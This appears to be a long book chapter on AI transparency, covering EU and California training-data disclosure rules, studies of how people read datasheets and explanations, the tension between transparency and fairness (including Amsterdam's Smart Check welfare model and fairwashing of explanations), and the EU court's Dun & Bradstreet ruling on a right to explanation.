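The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. The bank would not have to publish one for its small network, which isn't general-purpose, but if it rented a chatbot, the chatbot's maker would.

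Developers have to use the European Commission's six-page template, which covers the amount and kinds of data, the sources, and the steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must name their large public datasets and their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped. Small companies must list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The Commission asks for less detail about some sources to protect trade secrets.

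The template asks for amounts of data only in broad bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. One developer in the middle band could therefore have used 10,000 times as much text as another. Maynard, who collects these summaries, found a small open model with 3 billion parameters in the top band alongside GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

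California's law AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to publish only a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the law's stated goal is to help consumers compare systems and decide how much to trust them.

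OpenAI has published under both laws, so its two documents show how much detail each has produced. The table compares OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which is five short paragraphs long, with OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the EU template:

| What a reader might ask | California | European Union |
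|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | All OpenAI's systems | GPT-6 Astra and its later releases |
| How much data? | Trillions of tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, over 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Which public datasets? | None named | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages; others described in general terms |
| Which websites? | None named | Kinds of site, such as patent archives and government resources, but no names |
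| Data from users? | Yes, unless they opt out | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs |
| Text or images made by AI? | Yes | Yes, made with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and specialised models |
| When did collection start? | About 2018 | About March 2013, for web pages |

Nobody can use the California document to choose between two OpenAI models, because it covers all of them at once. The European one is much more specific, but it still doesn't name any websites. The two starting dates are also puzzling. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date presumably covers pages that someone else had archived, but readers have to work that out.

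### How companies have complied

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published the training data summaries California requires by the day the law took effect, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Elon Musk's xAI published one too but sued to stop the state from enforcing the law, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend enforcement. The appeal court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

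Compliance in Europe was slower. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models since the duty began in August 2025 with only brief passages about their data. An exhaustive search in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries published by 12 January 2026. The Commission could start enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) had counted 39 summaries.

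The AI Accountability Lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to need one. Four of the 46 are from IBM, even though the company had the highest score ever in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

The Lab has graded 64 of the summaries from A+ to F, once for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and once for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). Seven got A+ for usefulness, none of them from the largest AI companies. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the summaries for Anthropic's Fable models got C and D+. The researchers grade with a checklist (242 items in the published version), so the grades, like the Index's scores, don't measure what readers understood.

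As of August, the Lab had found no developer that named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers named Common Crawl but not which version they had used, so nobody could look up which pages that version contained. Some wrote that they "may" use a filter, which leaves open whether they did. The summaries were also hard to find, and researchers looking for them sometimes came across them only by accident.

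### Tracing an answer back to the data

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may care more about the training text behind it than about the whole dataset. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace for its open OLMo models. The tool looks for passages in the training data that match parts of an answer word for word and shows the user the documents they come from, which is far more detail than any summary gives.

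A match doesn't prove that the model got its answer from that document. Thousands of documents may contain the same common phrase, and the model may have learned a fact from a page that puts it in different words. Researchers in training data attribution ask the harder question of how the output would have changed without a particular example. The bank could test this by removing one past loan, training the network again and seeing whether the applicant's 0.41 changed. Testing every loan in the training set this way would take 40,000 more training runs, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead. The bank would also have to be careful about showing the applicant the result, since the most influential loans belong to other people.

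*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* reports interviews with ten practitioners, among whom training data attribution was not well known and therefore not used. They said data quality was often the most important factor in performance, but developers relied mainly on their own experience to choose data. End users were open to explanations based on training data but did not necessarily prioritize them.

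Tracing also requires access to the data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes describing a dataset from giving people access to it. Access can mean the whole dataset, part of it, or only a search that shows whether it contains a particular book or web page. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company used her drawings needs such a search, and neither law's summary provides it.

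She can't reliably find out by questioning the model either. Shen and colleagues explain that a model may have memorised a text without ever reproducing it. Outsiders also can't tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data. Journalists and scholars have therefore studied open datasets as substitutes. For example, the *Washington Post* analysed C4, an open collection of web text, because it could not examine the data behind ChatGPT, according to Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI*.

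### What ordinary readers notice

Anik and Bunt studied what non-experts make of the information in a datasheet. They rewrote it as short questions and answers, with charts, about how people collected the data, whom it covered, what it was suitable for and what problems it had. They tried an early version on 17 people, then showed an improved version to 27 others, nine of whom had some training in machine learning.

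Each person looked at explanations for four imaginary systems. Two of them, one for bail decisions and one for reading facial expressions, had obvious warning signs such as small samples, uneven numbers of men and women or of different races, and known problems with the data. The other two, for university admissions and speech recognition, had fairly balanced data. These are the median ratings:

| Rating (range) | Balanced data | Data with warning signs |
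|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5 | 4 |
| How far the explanation gave them ideas about the data (1–7) | 6 | 6 |

People had less trust in the systems with bad data, so they had taken in at least some of what they read. Yet even for those systems, the median ratings for trust and fairness were above the midpoint of the scale. Five participants said that simply having an explanation made them trust a system more, an effect that a company with something to hide could exploit. Eighteen said the demographics of the people in the data influenced them most, and 12 said this information helped them see possible bias.

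Expertise made no significant difference to the ratings. Four of the nine experts thought the explanations would be more useful to people with a background like theirs, but only one non-expert reported any trouble, which was that the English was a little hard. Six people said the data wasn't enough to judge fairness, and the three experts among them wanted to know how the system made its decisions.

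Anik and Bunt had no comparison group without explanations, and they relied on what people said about imaginary systems. The warning signs in the training data always appeared in the same two systems, one for bail and one for facial expressions, so these systems may also have seemed less trustworthy for reasons unrelated to the data.

People noticed much less when they had to find the problem in the training images themselves. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, ran three experiments with 769 people and 12 versions of a system for reading facial expressions. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes them:

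- In the first, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black.
- In the second, the data lacked enough faces of some groups. Some people, for example, saw only white faces in both categories.
- The third recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of images: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white, all Black, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

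The researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most people reported no bias. Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than white participants to notice bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People mostly began to see bias when the system made more mistakes on Black faces than on white ones, and then they ignored the training data and judged by the results.

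An earlier study by Chen and Sundar had a similar result. Before people used a system, the researchers showed them how workers had labelled its training images. According to Elon University's *Chris Chen publishes research exploring algorithmic bias and trust in artificial intelligence*, careful labelling raised people's trust, but not after the system's results showed racial bias.

The results may differ because the two studies presented the data differently. Anik and Bunt's participants saw charts and a list of known problems, while Chen and colleagues' participants had to spot a pattern across photographs. A summary can hide such a pattern. Suppose the bank reports that half of its 1,000 training applications came from north of the river and half from south, and that its officers approved half of the total. They may have approved 250 from each side, or 450 from the north and 50 from the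 south. Readers could tell which only if the bank also published the approvals for each side.

### Practices and reasons

*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that more detailed summaries would still leave out something important, because a list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why the developer included them or how anyone could object. In Orr's example, the public doesn't know how the leading companies' web crawlers find new pages or choose which to collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites from established institutions. OpenAI's European summary has a similar gap, since it describes how the company's crawler responds to websites that opt out but not how it selects sites to visit.

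Orr's criticism applies to datasheets too. People build datasets through trial and error and ad hoc choices, then describe the process as a tidy sequence of steps. Readers can't see that someone could have chosen differently. In the bank's case, a datasheet might record that the developer dropped applications without payslips, but not that a colleague had suggested accepting tax returns instead and the bank had rejected the idea because it meant extra work. A self-employed applicant would have much more to argue with if she knew that.

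Reasons are harder to check than contents, though. If the bank wrote that it had dropped the applications "to ensure data quality", nobody could easily prove otherwise. With a list of websites, a site's owner can check its own logs for visits from the company's crawler. Regulators who want reasons would probably need to see notes the company made when it chose the data, as well as the published explanation.

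### Readers other than users

Most users will never read a training summary, but the European template is mainly for people with a legal or professional interest in the data. The Commission lists copyright, data protection, consumer protection, non-discrimination and freedom of science among the rights the summary should help people exercise. A newspaper that knows a crawler's name can tell it not to crawl its site, so the AI Accountability Lab objected strongly when some companies, such as Mistral, left the name out. Popular AI points out that a California summary can show an illustrator which dataset to search and what period to check, even if it doesn't list her drawings.

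These benefits depend on details that the summaries often lack. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude, and the Lab found no information in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped. Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for this kind of mismatch between a policy's aims and the disclosures it requires. The template did call for domain names, so the omission is partly a failure to comply.

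Open Future doubts that individuals will learn from the summaries whether a company used their work, but still wants companies to complete them. It suspects that all the major developers train on much the same public material, and that properly completed lists of domains would show this. Governments might then spend less effort on disputes over individual works and more on making sure that some of the money from AI goes to the people and institutions that keep public information available. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues more modestly that basic information about sources is not enough for full accountability, but that other forms of regulation depend on it.

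Summaries could help the bank's self-employed applicants in a similar way. An auditor who learned that the bank had dropped 600 of these applicants' 1,000 applications from the training data could ask the bank to restore them, retrain the model and count how many decisions changed.

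## Transparency and fairness

The auditor who asks the bank to restore the self-employed applicants' records is using transparency to make a model fairer. Many people expect transparency and fairness to go together. According to *Beyond XAI* (2023), 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also name fairness. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) examined 175 articles that link the two and found them highly optimistic but often vague about how explanations would bring fairness, of what sort, and for whom.

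Much of this vagueness comes from treating three claims as one: that transparency makes a system fair, that it lets people detect unfairness, and that it makes people feel fairly treated. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an applicant may feel fairly treated by a bank whose model is biased against her, and everyone refused by a fair model may still think it unfair.

### A readable rule that refuses mostly one group

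Transparency does not guarantee fairness, as a very short model shows. Some writers say that transparency produces fairness. Deck and colleagues quote the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which describes explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness".

Suppose a bank's whole model is the rule "refuse anyone who lives in district D". Sixty per cent of people in group A live there, compared with 10 per cent in group B. The bank gets 1,000 applications from each group. In both groups, nine in ten applicants would repay a loan, whether or not they live in district D.

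| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 600 | 100 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 540 | 90 |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 90% | 90% |

Anyone can read this rule and apply it quickly. It doesn't mention either group, yet it refuses 60 per cent of one and 10 per cent of the other. The district works as a proxy, an input that stands in for a characteristic the model isn't given. Nobody could learn the refusal rates from the rule alone, because they depend on who lives in district D.

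People also have to say what they mean by "unfair", as the last row of the table shows. A refusal is equally likely to be a mistake in every group, so the bank could publish that row alone and call its rule fair. If people in district D did default more often, the bank would also have a business reason for the rule. People would then disagree about whether that reason was good enough, and rereading the rule wouldn't settle the disagreement.

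A fair outcome also does not require transparency. As Deck and colleagues point out, people can compare a model's results across groups without any explanation of how it works. A neural network that refused 20 per cent of each group would do better on this measure than the district rule, even if nobody understood its weights.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Real organisations usually take more care than this imaginary bank, and Amsterdam took more than most. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated together. The city could learn from a recent scandal in which the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud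 in childcare benefits and falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam chose an explainable boosting machine, the kind of readable additive model that did well in Billa and colleagues' benchmark, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model scored each application on 15 facts, including the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged those scoring above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It consulted outside experts, described the model on a public register, and gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model.

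In 2022 the city tried the model on earlier applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, presumably because some of the 15 facts still worked as proxies. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four ways to compare the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

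| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Of all applicants, share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Of all applicants, share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of applicants with nothing to investigate, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of flagged applicants, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. An unnecessary investigation can mean handing over bank statements or a home visit from an official, and the city wanted the groups to share that burden equally.

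Meeting this standard perfectly would still have left the two groups unequal on another measure, the share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were wrongly flagged. The figures imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 40 per cent of the non-Dutch. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 25.9 per cent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate (13.7 ÷ 53) and 34 per cent of the non-Dutch ones (13.7 ÷ 40). Programmers cannot remove this conflict while the groups differ in the share of people who have something to investigate. That difference may itself reflect past bias, because caseworkers had decided which applications counted as worth investigating.

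The city then retrained the model. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, the city gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the city went ahead with a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

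In the pilot, the model was biased in the opposite direction. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cutoff could have prevented the excess flags, but finds the new bias harder to explain. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000 on it.

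Smart Check was unusually transparent on all three accounts. Its structure was readable, specialists understood it, and the city had documented how it made the model. None of this prevented bias, and city staff discovered each new version of the bias by counting wrongful flags.

The public documentation is also out of date. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last updated in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the finding from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but it doesn't mention what happened in the pilot.

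Stopping the pilot didn't make the process fair, either. Applications went back to the city's caseworkers, whose reasoning nobody can inspect directly. The city had tested them too, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision in favour of a biased process.

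### Detecting unfairness

Openness did help people find Smart Check's faults. The journalists confirmed the city's results and discovered a bias against applicants with children, which the city hadn't looked for. Retraining the model to treat nationalities more equally had made that bias worse.

They found it in the model's results, not in its readable structure. Counting wrongful flags by group requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to and whether each flag was right. Data protection law stopped Amsterdam from handing over individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals, which the journalists had to take partly on trust. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts adds that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

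Explanations of how a model reaches its outputs are a different kind of evidence, and they can expose a problem. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study of models that predicted which young offenders would reoffend. Using LIME, the local approximation method, the researchers found that the models relied largely on static facts about the person wherever these were available. They concluded that the models were learning to be biased, and could then try remedies.

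A model can be unfair even if an explanation shows that it ignores protected characteristics such as race or gender. Many researchers use LIME or Shapley values to check how much a model relies on these characteristics. These methods would show that the district rule does not rely on them at all. Changing an applicant's group while leaving her address alone would also never change the decision. Both results would be true, and the bank could offer them as evidence that its rule was fair. But Deck and colleagues conclude that a low importance score for a protected characteristic is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal treatment of groups.

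A high score doesn't prove unfairness either. Deck and colleagues give the example of university admission tests, which richer students can afford to prepare for and retake. The same mark may therefore mean different things for different groups, and a model that uses the applicant's group as an input can adjust for this. Without this information, the model may apply the majority's pattern to everyone and make wrong predictions for other groups.

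Explanations are more useful once someone has found a disparity by comparing outcomes. An auditor who knew that the bank refused 60 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other could quickly find the cause by reading the district rule. If the bank used a neural network, she might find the same disparity but not know what to change.

### What people notice

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations help ordinary people recognise an unfair decision. They trained a logistic regression to predict reoffending from the Florida data behind COMPAS, with race as one of the inputs. They trained a second version on data processed to reduce racial bias. The processing cut the weight on being African American from 0.177 to −0.036 and left accuracy at about 67 per cent.

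In the original version, changing only the race would have reversed the prediction for 23 people. All of them were close to the cutoff, because the weight on race was too small to reverse a clear-cut prediction. So race affected everyone's score, but a test that looks for reversed decisions would show a problem for only a few people.

The researchers then recruited 160 people online. Each judged six cases, two of them cases in which race could reverse the prediction, and rated how fair the software's method was. Everyone saw one of four styles of explanation:

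- how much each input counted in general
- how often people with each characteristic reoffended in the training data
- which changes to this person's details would have reversed the prediction
- what had happened to similar people in the training data

People rated the processed version as fairer, and rated the model as less fair in cases where race could change the outcome. The two explanation styles that dealt with the individual case exposed these cases better than the two that described the model in general. The most effective style stated outright that the defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white.

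That explanation worked only on people who already objected to using race. About a third of the participants thought using race was fair or had no strong view, and they didn't rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. People who trusted machine learning became even more confident that the model was fair when they saw a general explanation of it. An explanation can show people what a model did, but they judge the model by standards they already hold. The unfair input in this study was labelled "race", so participants didn't have to work out that another input, such as district, was standing in for race.

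The earlier study *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) used the same four styles of explanation with invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, all of which went against the person concerned. When 325 people each saw only one style, the style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. It made a clear difference when another 65 people saw all four styles for the same case, and they thought worst of explanations that compared the person with a similar past customer. A refused applicant normally gets one letter from one bank, so her situation is closer to that of the people who saw only one style.

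Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people, some of whom objected to any decision based on statistics about others, however well a bank explained it. The paper's title comes from one participant's complaint that the system was reducing a human being to a percentage. The study did not include a biased model, so its results show what people think of explanations, not whether explanations help them detect bias.

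Publishing fairness figures instead of explanations would avoid the problem of proxies, but readers have to understand the figures. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) restated three common measures as plain-language rules for a hiring manager. *Demographic parity* requires the manager to make offers to the same share of male and female applicants. *Equal opportunity* requires equal rates for men and women of only one kind of mistake, such as turning down qualified people. *Equalized odds* requires equal rates of both kinds, so it also covers offers to unqualified people.

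In one study, 349 people answered questions about fairness rules for hiring, such as whether a rule always lets the manager hire only the most qualified applicants. The average score was 53 per cent. Most of the questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored close to half. People did worst on the rule about qualified applicants who don't get offers, and several wrote that they couldn't see why a manager would reject a qualified person. University graduates scored 14 percentage points higher than people who hadn't finished high school. How well people thought they understood the rule was unrelated to their score.

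People who understood the rules less well also disliked them less, though the link was weak in this survey. It had also appeared in an earlier survey of 147 people, in which those who disagreed with the rule got 7.0 of 9 questions right and those who agreed got 5.5. Saha and colleagues worry that serious problems could go uncorrected if the people who suffer from them are the least likely to protest. A less troubling explanation is that every fairness rule involves a sacrifice, which people can see only once they understand the rule.

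### Explanations that hide bias

The owner of a biased model can deliberately build explanations that hide its bias, which researchers call "fairwashing". Deck and colleagues review several methods for doing this.

One way to deceive LIME exploits the altered copies of a case that it runs through the model, many of which don't resemble real people. Suppose the bank writes a program that detects these copies. The program applies the district rule to real applicants but uses missed payments to decide the copies. LIME's explanation then shows missed payments as the deciding factor, while the bank still refuses 60 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B.

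The bank could also search for a simple model that looks fair and agrees with most of its real decisions, then present that model as the explanation. Or it could retrain a model to put little weight on the protected characteristic and rely on proxies for it instead. Dimanov and colleagues showed that this retraining can make a characteristic look unimportant while making outcomes more unequal between groups.

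An applicant can do very little about any of this. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a person who gets a single explanation from a system she can't inspect can't tell whether the explanation is false. John-Mathews found that even among honest explanations, companies have an incentive to choose the one least likely to reveal unfairness, because it brings them fewer complaints.

Explanations can also be unfair. A bank's letters might give the true reason to 95 per cent of refused applicants in one group but only 80 per cent in another. Refused applicants in the second group would then be more likely to waste time fixing the wrong thing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) criticises earlier surveys for overlooking this. It also argues that after-the-fact methods cannot reliably certify a model as fair if the people using them can only submit inputs and see outputs.

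Here a model that people can read has an advantage. If the bank has to publish the district rule and use it, it can't pretend that the rule is about missed payments. With an opaque model, a regulator can still compare the bank's decisions across groups, because a rigged explanation doesn't change those decisions. She has to use decisions about real applicants, though, because the program that recognises LIME's artificial cases might also recognise any she made up.

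### Feeling fairly treated

Much better evidence exists that explanations change how people feel. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. One group got an explanation of how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. All the ratings are on a seven-point scale:

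| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations help people understand the AI and show that the court respects their need to understand. That sense of respect accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

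Whether a drop in appeals is good depends on whether the rulings were right. Courts need losing parties to accept sound decisions, and a hopeless appeal wastes everyone's time and money. But courts also correct their mistakes through appeals. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations reduce the share who appeal from 50 to 40 per cent whether or not the ruling was right. Appeals against correct rulings fall from 450 to 360, which spares the courts 90 pointless appeals. Appeals against wrong rulings fall from 50 to 40, so ten people accept a wrong ruling they would otherwise have challenged.

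A better explanation would discourage people with weak cases and encourage people with strong ones. The reported results compare people who had an explanation with people who didn't, but they don't compare people who faced sound rulings with people who faced faulty ones. The importance of respect is worrying because a court can convey it just as well when the ruling is wrong.

Earlier research is mixed on how explanations affect perceived fairness. Starke and colleagues found that when explanations helped people understand that a result was biased, they rated it as less fair. Angerschmid and colleagues found that explanations could raise trust and perceived fairness even when the researchers had presented the system as unfair. Other studies in Deck and colleagues' survey suggest that getting any explanation makes its source more credible, and that people's views depend mostly on whether they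 got the result they wanted. Deck and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations should aim for appropriate perceptions of fairness, which are favourable only if the system is fair.

The feeling has some value, because being told why you lost is part of being treated fairly, whatever the outcome. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), who examine the right to an explanation when courts use AI, draw on utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of procedural justice, which offer different reasons for valuing a person's ability to contest a decision. If appeals matter only because they correct mistakes, a court could accept fewer of them as long as it caught as many errors. But an explanation that subtly dissuades people from appealing is harder to defend if they have a right to contest the ruling, even when the ruling is correct.

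People's sense of fairness also depends on who decides. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to judge legal decisions made by a human, an AI, or the two together, and found that full automation made decisions seem less fair. A court could therefore win people's trust by adding a human judge as well as by adding an explanation. With either change, a losing party still wouldn't know whether the AI's recommendation was biased unless the judge or the explanation gave her a way to check.

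### Publishing the goal, its mathematical form and the tests

Müller observed that a refused applicant wants a justification for the decision as well as its cause. Someone refused under the district rule already knows that she was refused because she lives in district D, but she still lacks a reason why the bank should be allowed to count that against her.

The philosophers Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose a form of transparency that deals with justification, which they call design publicity. As Ganapini (2021), in *Transparency as design publicity*, summarises it, the makers of a system should publish the goal it pursues, the mathematical form they gave that goal, and the tests and data they used to check whether the system achieves it. They should also state which values they built in and what they traded away. Applied to the two examples, this would give roughly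 the following:

| What the maker publishes | The district rule | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid bad loans | Investigate fewer applicants, find more errors among those investigated, and avoid bias |
| Mathematical form | Refuse if the address is in district D | Flag scores above 0.56, and equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged |
| Tests | None by group | Wrongful flags by characteristics such as gender and nationality, before and during the pilot |

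The gaps in the bank's column show that the bank didn't include fairness in its goal and never checked whom the rule refused. The Amsterdam column states a definite choice that critics can argue about. For example, they might accept that the city should spread wrongful investigations evenly but object that it should have compared only people with nothing to investigate.

Loi and colleagues doubt that counterfactual explanations give people what they need to judge whether a system is justified. Ganapini would still include such explanations because they can show that something has gone wrong. If a bank refuses an applicant because it recorded the wrong address, she needs to know that the address decided her case, and a statement of the bank's goals would not tell her that.

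A published goal can still be a bad one, and a maker can describe its goals in flattering terms. The formula and the tests are harder to misrepresent, because outsiders can compare them with the stated goal and the results. But some people will reject the goal itself. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and that using an algorithm on everybody was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

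Those objections could have stopped Smart Check or changed its purpose if the people with the power to do so had heard them in time. The Participation Council saw the plans in 2021. The city dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's comments, but went ahead against its advice. The elected city council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

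## What the law asks for, and on whose behalf

Amsterdam decided what to publish about Smart Check and when. The law could take that choice away by requiring organisations to use a clear model, explain themselves to a particular person, or publish information. The main European laws on personal data and AI mostly require one party to inform another, and they don't require a model that people can understand without added explanation. They differ in who must be informed and for what purpose.

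### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. When a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, such as refusing an online credit application, the GDPR lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long debated how much that covers. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered much of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

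A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated her by computer as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. The company gave her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", but claimed that the rest was protected as a trade secret. Yet the information it sent her showed very good credit standing.

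An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told CK enough, so she went to court again. The second court asked an expert what she needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The company was also to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Austrian judges then asked the EU court how much of this the GDPR required.

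### What the court required

The court started with the word "meaningful", whose meaning varies between the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest useful information, the Romanian one relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish ones important information. The English and German words can also mean that people can understand the information. The court decided that these meanings complement one another.

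The court then asked what the information was for. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions only in certain cases, for example when a contract requires one or the person has consented. In those two cases, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. They can't do this properly without knowing the reasons, so the court concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation".

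The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data, and she must be able to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The court added that the Austrian judges could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data about her would have changed the result.

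The law requires transparency to a person so that they can contest the decision. Sending an applicant all 14,301 weights would break the law, even though it might meet Erasmus and colleagues' standard of transparency.

The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must match the calculation the company used. If the "equal weighting" calculation gave CK a good score and the real one gave her a bad score, the company has to explain the difference. But the court did not say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, which was the purpose of the expert's list of other people's scores. The Austrian judges had worried that without such a check, a company could give false information.

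A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by citing trade secrets. If it thinks the explanation would reveal them or other people's data, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The court ruled this out because the interests must be weighed in each case.

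### What the refused applicant could demand

Suppose the bank refuses the applicant with 50 points and she asks why. If the bank uses the points table, it can send her the table with her points filled in. The table is a formula, but not a complex one, and it shows her every fact the bank used.

If the bank uses the neural network, it could list the forty facts and tell the applicant that she would have got the loan without the missed payment. That might be enough, but the judgment doesn't settle which changes the bank has to mention. If the bank uses the 21-parameter network, it could still mention only the missed payment and leave out her long service, which she has more reason to contest. She could argue that the "principles actually applied" include the effect of her long service, but she would first have to find out about that effect.

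The bank might also argue that a loan officer made the decision, so it wasn't fully automated. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court dealt with a similar argument in an earlier case, SCHUFA, where it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The bank's decision probably still counts as automated if the officer only passes on the result of a fixed cutoff. If the officer really reconsiders each case, the decision might fall outside this part of the GDPR.

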